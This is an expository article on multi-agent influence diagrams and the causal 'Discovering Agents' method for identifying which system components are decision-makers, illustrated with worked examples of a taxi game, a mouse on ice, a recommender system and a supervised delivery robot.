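# One agent or several? Finding agents in causal graphs when different components make different decisions

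## Influence diagrams and the question of who makes each decision

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what somebody can choose, what they know when they choose, and what they are trying to get. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, does the same for a game with several players. Computer scientists developed MAIDs to make large games easier to solve, and AI safety researchers have since used them to work out what an artificial system has reason to do. Whoever draws a MAID must first decide which choices belong to whom, which is obvious for two people playing chess but takes thought for a lot of software.

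A woman asks an AI assistant which boiler to buy. A language model turns her question into a search query, and a ranking tool picks ten pages out of the thousands that match. She reads a few of them and orders a boiler. The model, the tool and the buyer have each made a selection that narrowed the next one. One could count the buyer as the only decision-maker and the other two as her instruments. But if the tool's maker tuned it to favour pages that carry advertisements, the ranking serves an aim she does not share, and two seems a better count. The model may be a third. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to settle such questions by experiment, using a particular kind of graph.

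### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph every variable is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. For the boiler, the arrows run Question → Query → Results → Purchase, with a further arrow from Question straight to Purchase, since the buyer knows what she wanted whatever the search turned up. The arrows may not form a circle. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, and Y comes with a probability distribution that depends on their values: a given query might put an advertiser's page on top 30% of the time. Multiplying these distributions together, one for each variable, gives the probability of any complete run of events:

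P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

An intervention changes, from outside the system, how a variable gets its value. A hard intervention, written do(Y = y), fixes Y at y and cuts the arrows into it, so nothing upstream affects Y, though Y still affects variables downstream. A soft intervention lets Y keep varying but replaces the distribution it is drawn from.

Forcing a variable to take a value can lead to a different expected utility than observing that value. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives an example from military deterrence. A state is strong or weak with equal probability, and it sends an adversary either an explicit warning or a vague one. In the equilibrium considered, only the strong state sends explicit warnings, and the adversary, which can see how strong the state is, attacks only the weak one.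 The state's utility is 1 if it is not attacked and −1 if it is attacked while weak. Observing an explicit warning implies that the state is strong, so the expected utility given that observation is 1. If allies instead force the state to send an explicit warning whether it is strong or weak, the warning no longer indicates strength. The adversary still attacks the weak state, so the expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

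### Decisions, utilities and owners

An influence diagram is a causal graph whose variables are sorted into three types. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the variables an agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the ones it tries to make high. The rest are chance nodes, drawn as circles, and the modeller supplies their distributions. A decision node has no distribution until the agent picks one, and an arrow into it means the agent knows the value at the other end when it chooses. The agent's decision rule maps what it knows at that point to what it does, possibly with some randomness.

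An ordinary influence diagram represents one decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extends this to several by assigning an agent to every decision node and every utility node. Drawings usually show the agent by colour.

Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, illustrate this with an autonomous taxi. A city wants to discourage surplus taxis, so it sets a quota of journeys. The taxi decides whether to offer a passenger, Alice, a discount, and Alice decides whether to accept the ride. If the taxi is short of its quota and Alice turns it down, the taxi pays a penalty. The graph has five nodes:

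- Q, a chance node: whether the taxi has met its quota.
- T, the taxi's decision: discount or full fare. An arrow from Q means that the taxi knows how it stands.
- A, Alice's decision: accept or reject. An arrow from T means that she sees the fare.
- The taxi's utility, with arrows from Q, T and A.
- Alice's utility, with arrows from T and A.

There is no arrow from Q to A, so Alice does not know the quota status when she decides. (She may be able to guess it from the fare, which is a different matter.)

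We can solve the game by hand using some invented numbers. The full fare is 10 and the discounted fare is 6. A trip costs the taxi 7, so it earns 3 at the full fare and loses 1 at the discounted fare. The ride is worth 8 to Alice, so she gains 2 at the discounted fare and loses 2 at the full fare. The penalty is 5, and the taxi has met its quota half the time.

A set of decision rules, one for each decision, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing its own rules while everyone else's stay put. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative set of rules σᵢ that i could adopt,

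EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where πᵢ is the set of rules that i uses, π₋ᵢ is everybody else's, and EUᵢ is the expected sum of i's utility nodes. An agent with two decisions may change both rules at once when it looks for an improvement. That detail will matter.

Alice's best rule is to accept a discount and reject a full fare. Given that rule, a taxi short of its quota offers the discount, because a loss of 1 is better than a penalty of 5. A taxi that has met its quota would lose 1 by offering the discount and nothing by being rejected, so it asks for the full fare, which Alice rejects. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with an expected utility of −0.5 for the taxi and 1 for Alice.

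There is another Nash equilibrium, in which Alice rejects every offer and the taxi never gives a discount. Neither gains by changing rules alone, because Alice would refuse any discount the taxi offered, and the taxi would not offer one even if Alice were willing to accept it. The taxi expects −2.5 and Alice 0, and both would gain if they changed their rules together. Subgame perfection, the standard refinement, rules out this equilibrium because Alice would do better to accept a discount if she were offered one.

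### Ownership is an input

The modeller has to specify the agents in a MAID. The formal definition in Koller and Milch's 2001 symposium paper starts from a set of agents and assigns each one its own decision variables, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also makes the list of agents part of the model. Expected utilities and equilibria are calculated with the agents and their nodes already fixed, so the calculation won't reveal the error if the modeller has assigned a node to the wrong agent.

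Even the choice between a chance node and a decision node is up to the modeller. Vonk and colleagues model their deterrence example with several kinds of graph. The adversary's attack is a chance node in the influence diagram, where only the deterring state makes decisions, but it is a second agent's decision in the MAID. Vonk and colleagues also point out that the state's military strength, which modellers often treat as a chance node, may not be one if the state can build up its forces. They advise classifying nodes carefully and with the research question in mind, which is sensible but doesn't give modellers a procedure to follow. Kenton and colleagues are blunter, writing that the causal model is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification".

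In the taxi example, changing the colours, which show who owns each decision and utility, can change the outcome even if every arrow and number stays the same. Suppose one company runs the taxi, books Alice's rides, and counts her utility as its own. The fare then cancels out, so a ride is worth 8 − 7 = 1 whatever the price, and the company accepts every ride. Suppose instead that the company makes both decisions but cares only about the taxi's profit, so that Alice's utility becomes an ordinary outcome that nobody pursues. The company then charges the full fare and accepts on her behalf.

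| Owner of each node | What happens | Taxi | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi and Alice each own their decision and their utility | Discount only when short of quota; a ride only then | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One agent owns both decisions and both utilities | A ride every time, at either fare | depends on fare | depends on fare | 1 |
| One agent owns both decisions and only the taxi's utility | A ride every time, at full fare | 3 | −2 | 1 |

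The first row uses the sensible equilibrium. The difference between the first two rows comes from joint optimisation. Separate owners each respond to what the other does, and they lose the ride worth 1 whenever the taxi has met its quota, because neither fare benefits both of them. A single owner with both utilities would not lose that ride. It also could not stay in the silly equilibrium, since it can change both rules at once.

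Ownership also affects what information is useful to each party. With two owners, a taxi that could not see its quota status would do best to discount every time, for an expected utility of −1, so seeing the status is worth 0.5 to it. With one owner, the status is worth nothing because the company accepts every ride anyway. Whether the taxi has an incentive to monitor its journey count therefore depends on whether the diagram assigns the decisions to one owner or two.

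*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) classifies an agent's motives in terms that depend on which agent makes each decision. A decision has a direct effect if it can influence the agent's own utility by some route that does not pass through another agent's decision. Manipulation means influencing another agent by way of that agent's utility. Revealing-denying means letting information through to another agent or holding it back. In the boiler search, suppose the language model words its query in a way that keeps cheap boilers off the results page. If the language model and the buyer are one agent, this is a filter, good or bad, in that agent's own search. If they are two agents, the language model is controlling what another agent learns, and a safety analyst would want to examine it much more closely.

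### Mechanisms, and the timing of a change

If the colours matter this much, we should have evidence for them. Kenton and colleagues look for it in how decision rules respond to changes elsewhere. An ordinary MAID leaves these responses out. Its arrows show what affects the taxi's offer on a given day, but not why the taxi uses the rule it does.

A mechanised causal graph gives every variable one extra parent, a mechanism node, which stands for the rule or distribution that produces the variable. The mechanism for Q is the chance of having met the quota, the mechanism for Alice's utility is the formula that turns fare and ride into a payoff, and the mechanism for a decision is its decision rule. Unlike the original graph, a mechanised graph can have arrows between mechanisms. An arrow runs into a decision rule from each mechanism that is strategically relevant to it, meaning that a change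 in that mechanism can change which rule is best.

In the taxi game, Fox and colleagues find that the taxi's rule relies on the taxi's own payoffs and on Alice's rule, while Alice's rule relies only on her payoffs. This holds for the invented numbers. If the value of the ride rises from 8 to 11, Alice accepts the full fare, so the taxi stops discounting and earns 3 a trip. The taxi's rule changes only because hers did. If her rule were held fixed, the taxi would have no reason to change its own, so no arrow runs directly from her payoffs to its rule. Changing how often the taxi meets its quota changes neither rule, since the taxi can see the status before it chooses and Alice has no use for it. Alice also doesn't need to know the taxi's rule, because she can see the fare.

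Sometimes two decisions depend on each other. In the job-market game that Hammond and colleagues use as a running example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is hard-working. Whether a degree benefits the worker depends on how the system treats graduates, and how the system should treat graduates depends on which workers get degrees. The mechanism nodes then form a cycle, which is not allowed in the original graph. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) shows that equilibria are easier to compute when the dependencies between decisions contain no cycles.

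An experimenter who wants to see these arrows has to time the intervention carefully. Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions, where a policy is an agent's full set of decision rules. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism node before the agents choose their policies, and the agents know about the change and can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the agents have chosen, when they can no longer adapt, and leaves all the rules as they were.

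If the city abolishes the taxi's penalty and the taxi learns of this before choosing its rule, it never discounts again, Alice never rides, and both have an expected utility of 0. If the city instead abolishes the penalty after the rules are in place, without announcing it, the taxi keeps discounting whenever it is short of its quota and loses 1 each time, though it no longer has a penalty to avoid. Its expected utility stays at −0.5 and Alice's at 1. This second experiment would wrongly suggest that penalties have no influence on the taxi's discounts.

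The gap is wider in the job-market game. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers a hard worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard one. The two types are equally common. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing from a degree and does best by hiring everybody, and Hammond and colleagues calculate the worker's expected utility as 17/4. If the firm doesn't know, the worker's expected utility depends on which equilibrium the two were in before the lottery. In one equilibrium, workers never go to university and the firm rejects anyone who did. Under a secret lottery, the half who go are then rejected and average −3/2, while the other half get 5, so the worker's expected utility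 is 7/4.

In practice, some agents may know about a change while others do not. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the theory to such cases in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. They imagine a worker with a rival job offer that the firm has not heard of, and a firm with new hiring quotas that it has not told the worker about. Each side adapts only to the change it knows about. The same would be true of the boiler search if the ranking tool's maker changed the formula and told the model's developer but not the buyer. If the buyer then carried on as before, this would not be evidence that she makes no decisions.

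Kenton and colleagues give "before the rules are chosen" a practical meaning in terms of repeated play. Suppose the taxi and Alice meet every morning for a year, each adjusting to how earlier mornings went. A change that applies every morning is an intervention on a mechanism, because the two have time to learn about it, and the new decision rules are whatever behaviour they settle into. A change on one morning, after their behaviour has settled, is an intervention on an ordinary variable. This makes it possible to run the experiment on a system without knowing in advance who its agents are, and Kenton and colleagues base their method on it. They make a lasting change to what a component's output leads to, see whether the component adapts, and use the pattern of adaptation to assign the decisions to agents.

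## Testing which components decide and what they aim at

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm with a rock. The rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe, so somebody who looked only at the result might think it was there for that purpose. The firm charges whatever price brings in the most profit. Both are optimal in their current circumstances, and they differ only in how they would respond to a change. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but the firm would probably change its price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

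An earlier proposal, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018, used only actual behaviour. It counts something as an agent if naming an objective makes the description of its behaviour much shorter. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock may pass this test by accident. They also point out that a system with one yes-or-no choice could never pass, because its behaviour already has the shortest possible description.

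Almost anything is optimal for some goal if the goal can be chosen afterwards. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows this formally. It treats a mechanism as an agent, relative to a given utility function, if the mechanism's rule is a rational response to that utility whatever the other mechanisms are. With a constant utility function, every rule is equally good, so every variable qualifies as an agent, including the rock. Describing the rock this way leads to no false predictions, but it doesn't help predict anything. The paper therefore calls an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

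### A mouse on ice

The running example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

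The three ordinary variables are the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square it ends up in (X) and whether it gets cheese (U), with arrows D → X → U. The mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule, for X it is the ice (summed up by p), and for U it is the placement of the cheese (summed up by q).

The chance of cheese for each direction is

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

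so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to find out, the two numbers swap and the mouse should go left. In general, right beats left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at the starting values. The best direction depends only on whether that product is positive or negative.

| | Cheese usually on the right (q = 0.9) | Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) |
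|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually lands where it aims (p = 0.75) | goes right | goes left |
| Mouse usually slides the other way (p = 0.25) | goes left | goes right |

The mouse's rule changes along either row, where only the cheese changes, and down either column, where only the ice changes. So both the cheese and the ice affect the rule directly.

### Drawing the arrows

Algorithm 1 in *Discovering Agents* does the same thing systematically, without assuming which node is the mouse. It treats the three variables and three mechanisms as six nodes and tests them two at a time. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes the other four nodes, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. The algorithm draws the arrow if the distribution changes under at least one setting of the other four nodes, and otherwise leaves it out. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out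 discovery, since the experimenter controls every node except V.

Fixing the other nodes separates direct effects from indirect ones. The mouse's direction (D) affects whether it gets cheese (U) only through where it ends up (X). Once the experimenter fixes X, changing D does not change U, so the graph has no arrow from D to U.

The experimenter needs to try every setting of the other nodes. If the ice is so slippery that p = 0.5, the mouse lands on either side with equal probability whatever it chooses, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to choose differently. An experimenter who tested only on that ice would miss the arrow from the cheese to the rule. A change can also be too small to reveal the arrow. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still finds the cheese 55% of the time, against 45% for going left, so a perfectly rational mouse still goes right.

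After finding the arrows, the algorithm sorts them into arrows between ordinary variables (D → X and X → U), arrows from a mechanism to the variable it governs, and arrows between mechanisms (ice → rule and cheese → rule). If it finds any other kind of arrow, it stops and reports an error, because the chosen variables do not form a mechanised causal graph.

This error could come up often with people. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post presenting the work, Roman Leventov objects that agents who reflect can switch policy after a single event. The method assumes that a change on a single morning doesn't alter the rule. If someone slips badly once and never goes that way again, the slip has changed their rule, which means there is an arrow from an ordinary variable into a mechanism. The algorithm would then produce no graph, if the experiment was fine-grained enough to detect the switch.

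### Terminal edges

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but for different reasons. The mouse wants the cheese, and it cares where it lands only because the cheese may be there. To tell these apart, the algorithm uses a special kind of mechanism intervention, a lasting change that makes a variable ignore its ordinary parents. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

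- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects.
- V's mechanism stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects.

Two tests show that the edge from the cheese (U) to the mouse's rule is terminal. The first cuts U off from its effects. U has none, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still switches from right to left when q goes from 0.9 to 0.1. The second cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects, for example with a conveyor belt that carries the mouse to the right-hand square whichever way it sets out. The mouse's chance of cheese now falls from 0.9 to 0.1 whichever direction it chooses, so it has no reason to change its rule, and the response disappears.

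To test the edge from the ice, the experimenter cuts the mouse's position off from its effects by handing out cheese on a coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then gets cheese half the time on either side, so it has nothing to gain by switching when p goes from 0.75 to 0.25. The edge is not terminal, because the mouse's response to p would have to remain after this cut, and it disappears.

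The result changes if the right-hand square is warm and the mouse values being there at 0.2, on top of any cheese. With the coin toss in place, going right is worth 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.65 and going left is worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55. At p = 0.25 these values swap and the mouse goes left. The arrow from the ice remains after the cut, so it is terminal, and this mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake.

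*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a short account for general readers, describes terminal edges by the first condition alone. That is enough for the mouse, but the condition about cutting off V is needed for mechanisms that change without aiming at anything, such as the click predictor in a recommender system. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing what the user thinks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers fit the predictor to past user data, a change in how people react to recommended content will also change the predictor, so the arrow runs from the users' reactions to the mechanism of predicted clicks.

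Predicted clicks have no further effects in that graph, so there is nothing to cut below them and the predictor keeps responding. The edge is therefore not terminal, and the algorithm does not label the predictor a decision. The definition of a non-trivial agent in Jørgensen and colleagues is looser here. Under a constant utility every rule counts as rational, so a mechanism that changes for any reason would satisfy the definition.

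The predictor still matters for safety, because the recommender adapts to it. Changing how people react to content changes the predictor, which changes what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, if the predictor was built this way, the system may be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way after all. The original diagram doesn't show this because it leaves out mechanisms.

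The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, a utility if one runs out of it, and a chance node otherwise. In the original mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node. The terminal edges also determine which decisions belong to the same agent. If a system has no arrows between mechanisms, the algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

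### When the test is guaranteed to work

Given complete data from every possible intervention, Algorithm 1 returns the correct graph. The proof is one line because the algorithm only checks the definitions. Proving that the labels then pick out the real decisions and utilities is harder and relies on extreme experiments. For example, an experimenter removes the ice, so that the mouse always lands where it aims, and always puts the cheese on the right. A mouse that wants cheese goes right. If the experimenter then always puts the cheese on the left, the mouse must change its rule. The same method works on longer chains. The experimenter sets each variable between the decision and the utility to copy the one before it, then flips the last one.

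The test requires an experimenter who can set any mechanism to any function, and an agent that always chooses optimally and breaks ties the same way every time. On the conveyor belt, the mouse is indifferent between left and right. If it happens to switch direction when the cheese moves, the test detects a response where there should be none and removes the terminal label from the cheese arrow. The mouse would then no longer count as a decision-maker.

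Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the method will find a real decision, though it may report false ones too. The graph must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make an intervention that changes which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to it.

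### How a component finds out

That last condition doesn't specify how a component must adapt. It might adapt because someone tells it about the change, because it keeps learning, because engineers retrain it, or because its designers build something else. The same component can meet the condition if one of these counts and fail it if only another does.

A reinforcement-learning policy is a program that has learned by trial and error which actions earn reward. Suppose engineers train one on the mouse's problem with q = 0.9, and it learns to go right. They freeze the policy, and then the experimenter moves the cheese.

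| How the change reaches the system | What the experimenter does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In context | Describes the new odds in the policy's input | It still goes right, unless its training taught it to use such information |
| Continued learning | Unfreezes the policy and lets it keep playing | It drifts to the left as the cheese stops turning up |
| Retraining | Has engineers train a new policy with q = 0.1 | The new policy goes left |
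| Redesign | Tells the engineers before they build anything | They build something that goes left |

The frozen policy keeps heading right and finds the cheese 30% of the time, although it could have found it 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a learned policy is not, in general, an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They treat a thermostat the same way. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. If its designers had known about the rewired heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

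Leventov finds it counterintuitive to treat a thermostat plus its history as an agent, since most people think of an agent as a physical thing. This approach could also count too many things as agents. If a plumber picked a rock because it fitted a pipe, and would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, then the rock together with the plumber's choice adapts. By that reasoning, almost everything made or chosen on purpose counts. Kenton and colleagues accept this inconvenience because they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

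In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum summary of the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Coauthor Tom Everitt answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. He suggested the name "proper agents" for agents that can adapt without being remade, a category that would include humans, but called his thoughts on this half-developed.

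Any test result should therefore be reported with its channel, because adapting when retrained is a different finding from adapting when told. Somebody worried about a system already in use will usually want to know whether it adapts when told, since such a system can react, while running, to circumstances nobody trained it for. A policy that adapts only when retrained cannot do this, though it may still pursue the goal its training gave it in conditions where that does harm.

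MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, arrange the channels on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the level of learning from others, because users can teach them some things in the prompt. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, similarly distinguish adapting with existing knowledge from adapting by retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. The doctor can't relearn the job by experimenting at random on the patients, and has to use existing knowledge to work out what the treatment changes.

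A frozen language model is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, so a message in its prompt describing the new odds changes its input but not the mapping. If the experimenter includes the message among the graph's ordinary variables, moving the cheese affects an ordinary variable that it does not govern, and Algorithm 1 reports an error. The experimenter therefore has to leave the message out of the graph and treat it as part of how the decision rule comes about. The rule in the graph then maps only the remaining inputs to the action, and it changes when the message changes.

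Carey's more general objection was that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and he doubted that this question has an objectively right answer. Everitt agreed that the method depends on dividing up the variables, and pointed to an appendix of the paper that derives the division from repeated play. In the appendix, a bandit algorithm (a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a reward) chooses an option in each round, and its policy in round two depends on what it chose and earned in round one. Leaving out the first round's choice and reward, and merging the mechanisms of the two rounds, gives an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. This works for a component that plays the same game many times, but it helps less with a one-off decision.

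### What the testing costs

Suppose each of the six nodes in the mouse's graph has two settings. Leave-one-out discovery tests 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of nodes. For each pair, the other four nodes have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of settings, so the algorithm makes at most 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons. It can stop testing a pair as soon as it finds a difference, but it must check all 16 combinations to establish that an arrow is missing. The graph has 7 arrows, so 23 are missing, and the algorithm needs at least 23 × 16 + 7 = 375 comparisons.

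Many comparisons use the same data. Leaving each node free in turn and trying every combination of values for the other five takes 6 × 32 = 192 set-ups. Labelling the terminal edges requires further set-ups in which variables ignore their parents.

Four variables with their mechanisms need up to 3,584 comparisons, five need up to 23,040, and ten need up to nearly 100 million. When asked in the comments, Kenton guessed that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered it in great detail. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the algorithm as written also goes through the combinations of everything else, and the number of those grows exponentially.

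An experimenter who assumes more needs far fewer experiments. If we already know which variables are mechanisms, changes to ordinary variables come too late to affect the mouse's rule, so only the ice and the cheese need to be varied. Four training runs, one for each cell of the table above, are then enough to find the arrows into the rule. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods of causal discovery, which usually require stronger assumptions. Merging variables can also reduce the work, though it may change how many agents the method finds.

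The set-ups also differ in how much computation they need. Testing a component in context might take a few hundred short prompts, whereas retraining takes a training run for every combination. Measuring a mechanism also takes many rounds of play, and Kenton and colleagues note that measuring it exactly would take infinitely many.

Everitt wrote in the comments that the main value of the work is conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". When a reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly discusses experiments and real systems, he conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. His considered view, in the fuller thread under the post by Kenton and colleagues, was that the experiment could be run in principle, and that this disciplines one's thinking even if nobody runs it. The mouse example partly supports him, since arithmetic alone was enough to settle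 every arrow. But the arithmetic assumed that the mouse wants cheese and chooses optimally. When software's aims are in doubt, such assumptions are what one needs to test, and working through the experiment on paper would only return them.

### Noise and partial adaptation

Real components respond inconsistently. Suppose the mouse takes the better direction only 60% of the time, so it goes right on 60% of mornings when the cheese is usually on the right and on 40% when it is usually on the left. Over 20 mornings in each condition, we would expect about 12 trips to the right against 8, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Over 200 mornings in each condition, we would expect about 120 against 80, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

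The algorithm makes this worse because it draws an arrow if any one of the 16 comparisons for a pair shows a difference. At the conventional 5% threshold, each comparison has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a difference that isn't there. The chance of at least one false alarm in 16 independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, so the graph would show arrows for more than half of the pairs that should have none. A threshold of about 0.3% per comparison lowers this chance to 5%, but it requires more data and misses weak responses that are real.

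False alarms can make the ice look as if it responds to the cheese, and they can also keep the algorithm from identifying the mouse as an agent. When the experimenter cuts off the mouse's choice, a single chance difference is enough for the algorithm to delete the terminal label.

Systematic errors of judgement make agents harder to find, even with unlimited data. Richens and Everitt study how to recover the causal structure of an environment by watching how an agent adapts to changes in it. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of the type they consider, an agent that adapts perfectly to a large enough set of changes reveals the whole causal structure behind its utility. If the agent falls short of the best policy, the errors in the recovered model grow with the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Their theorem does not cover problems like the mouse's,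 where the choice affects the utility through the environment, but they expect it to extend to them. The same limit should apply to finding agents. If a component adapts only roughly, weak arrows into its decision rule will be missed.

MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how fast and how well a system adapts. Regret, the gap between what the system achieves and the best it could have achieved, is one measure of how well it adapts. After the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that keeps going right finds it 30% of the time, when the best possible rate is 70%, so its regret is 0.40. A mouse that goes left 80% of the time finds the cheese 62% of the time, for a regret of 0.08, and one that goes left 55% of the time finds it 52% of the time, for a regret of 0.18. Given enough data, a yes-or-no arrow doesn't distinguish the last two mice.

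Many systems also ignore small incentives. For example, a mouse might habitually go right and switch only when going left is better by at least 0.1. If the experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.45, going left is better by only 0.05, so the mouse keeps going right. If q is lowered to 0.35, going left is better by 0.15, and the mouse switches. An experimenter who tried only the smaller change would wrongly conclude that the mouse, like the rock, does not adapt.

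## Grouping decisions into agents

Algorithm 2 in *Discovering Agents* turns the output of Algorithm 1 into a game graph without further experiments. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters it and a utility if one leaves it, as it did for the mouse. It then groups the decisions and utilities that are connected by terminal edges, regardless of the edges' direction, and gives each group its own colour to represent one agent.

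The mouse's choice and the cheese share a colour, but the grouping only starts to matter with two or more decisions.

### Two decisions with one utility

Kenton and colleagues test the grouping on a decision problem from Langlois and Everitt (2021), in which a human can override an agent's choices. The agent makes two decisions in a row, and each affects the world only through another variable, the action actually carried out.

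In an example with invented numbers, a delivery robot passes two junctions and chooses a fast or slow lane at each. The fast lane takes 2 minutes and the slow lane 5. A supervisor sometimes refuses the fast lane and sends the robot on a 10-minute detour. The robot loses 1 unit of utility for every minute on the road.

If the supervisor refuses a quarter of the time, the fast lane takes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 minutes on average, so the robot chooses it. If the supervisor refuses half the time, the fast lane averages 6 minutes and the slow lane is better. The robot's rule at each junction therefore depends on how often the supervisor refuses. The edge representing this dependence is not terminal, because the robot would have no reason to respond to refusals if its utility no longer depended on its route.

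The edges from the utility are terminal. If engineers reverse the utility so that the robot gains 1 for every minute, then with refusals at a quarter it now prefers the slow lane at both junctions, and nothing lies downstream of the utility that could explain the change. Both decision rules respond to the same utility, so Algorithm 2 gives the two decisions the same colour and correctly reports one agent.

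The supervisor gets no colour because, in the example, the refusals are a fixed habit. If the graph included accidents, and the supervisor refused more often when accidents became more harmful, the refusals would be a decision and the supervisor would be a second agent.

Langlois and Everitt drew the agent's decision rule as an ordinary node, with an arrow into it from the override. A reader could take this to mean that the robot sees whether the supervisor will refuse before choosing a lane. In the mechanised graph, the robot's rule depends on how often the supervisor refuses, but the robot doesn't know whether the supervisor will refuse this time.

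Algorithm 2 can also put one variable in two categories. Suppose a father decides whether to offer his daughter pocket money for doing her homework, and he values her choosing to do it, regardless of the outcome. Her choice is a decision because it responds to her own payoffs, and also a utility because his decision rule responds to how she chooses. The algorithm as written adds her choice to both lists and then colours father and daughter as one agent. A game graph allows each variable only one type, so the modeller needs to add a separate node for the father's satisfaction.

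### Five assumptions and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the grouping is correct under five assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. Each connected set of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent, and contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent does the best it can in every situation it could face, including situations that its own rules would never lead to.
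3. An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

By Theorem 1, if a real system is a game that meets all five conditions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns its true game graph, with every arrow, label and grouping correct. The abstract of the later journal version, republished as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds a qualification missing from the original abstract: the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

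The mouse example showed what Assumptions 2, 3 and 5 require. Assumption 4 comes close to assuming part of the answer. The proof has to show that the algorithm never mistakes a chance node for a decision, and it does so by assuming that only decisions behave in the way the algorithm looks for. The theorem therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that a thermostat and its designers together make a decision, because it counts any system that adapts in the right way as a decision-maker from the start.

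Kenton and colleagues consider Assumption 1 the most restrictive, and all the examples they give of the method failing are cases that violate it.

### What counts as connected

Assumption 1 links an agent's decision to one of its utilities whenever the arrows lead from the decision to the utility without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each cluster of linked nodes must be one whole agent.

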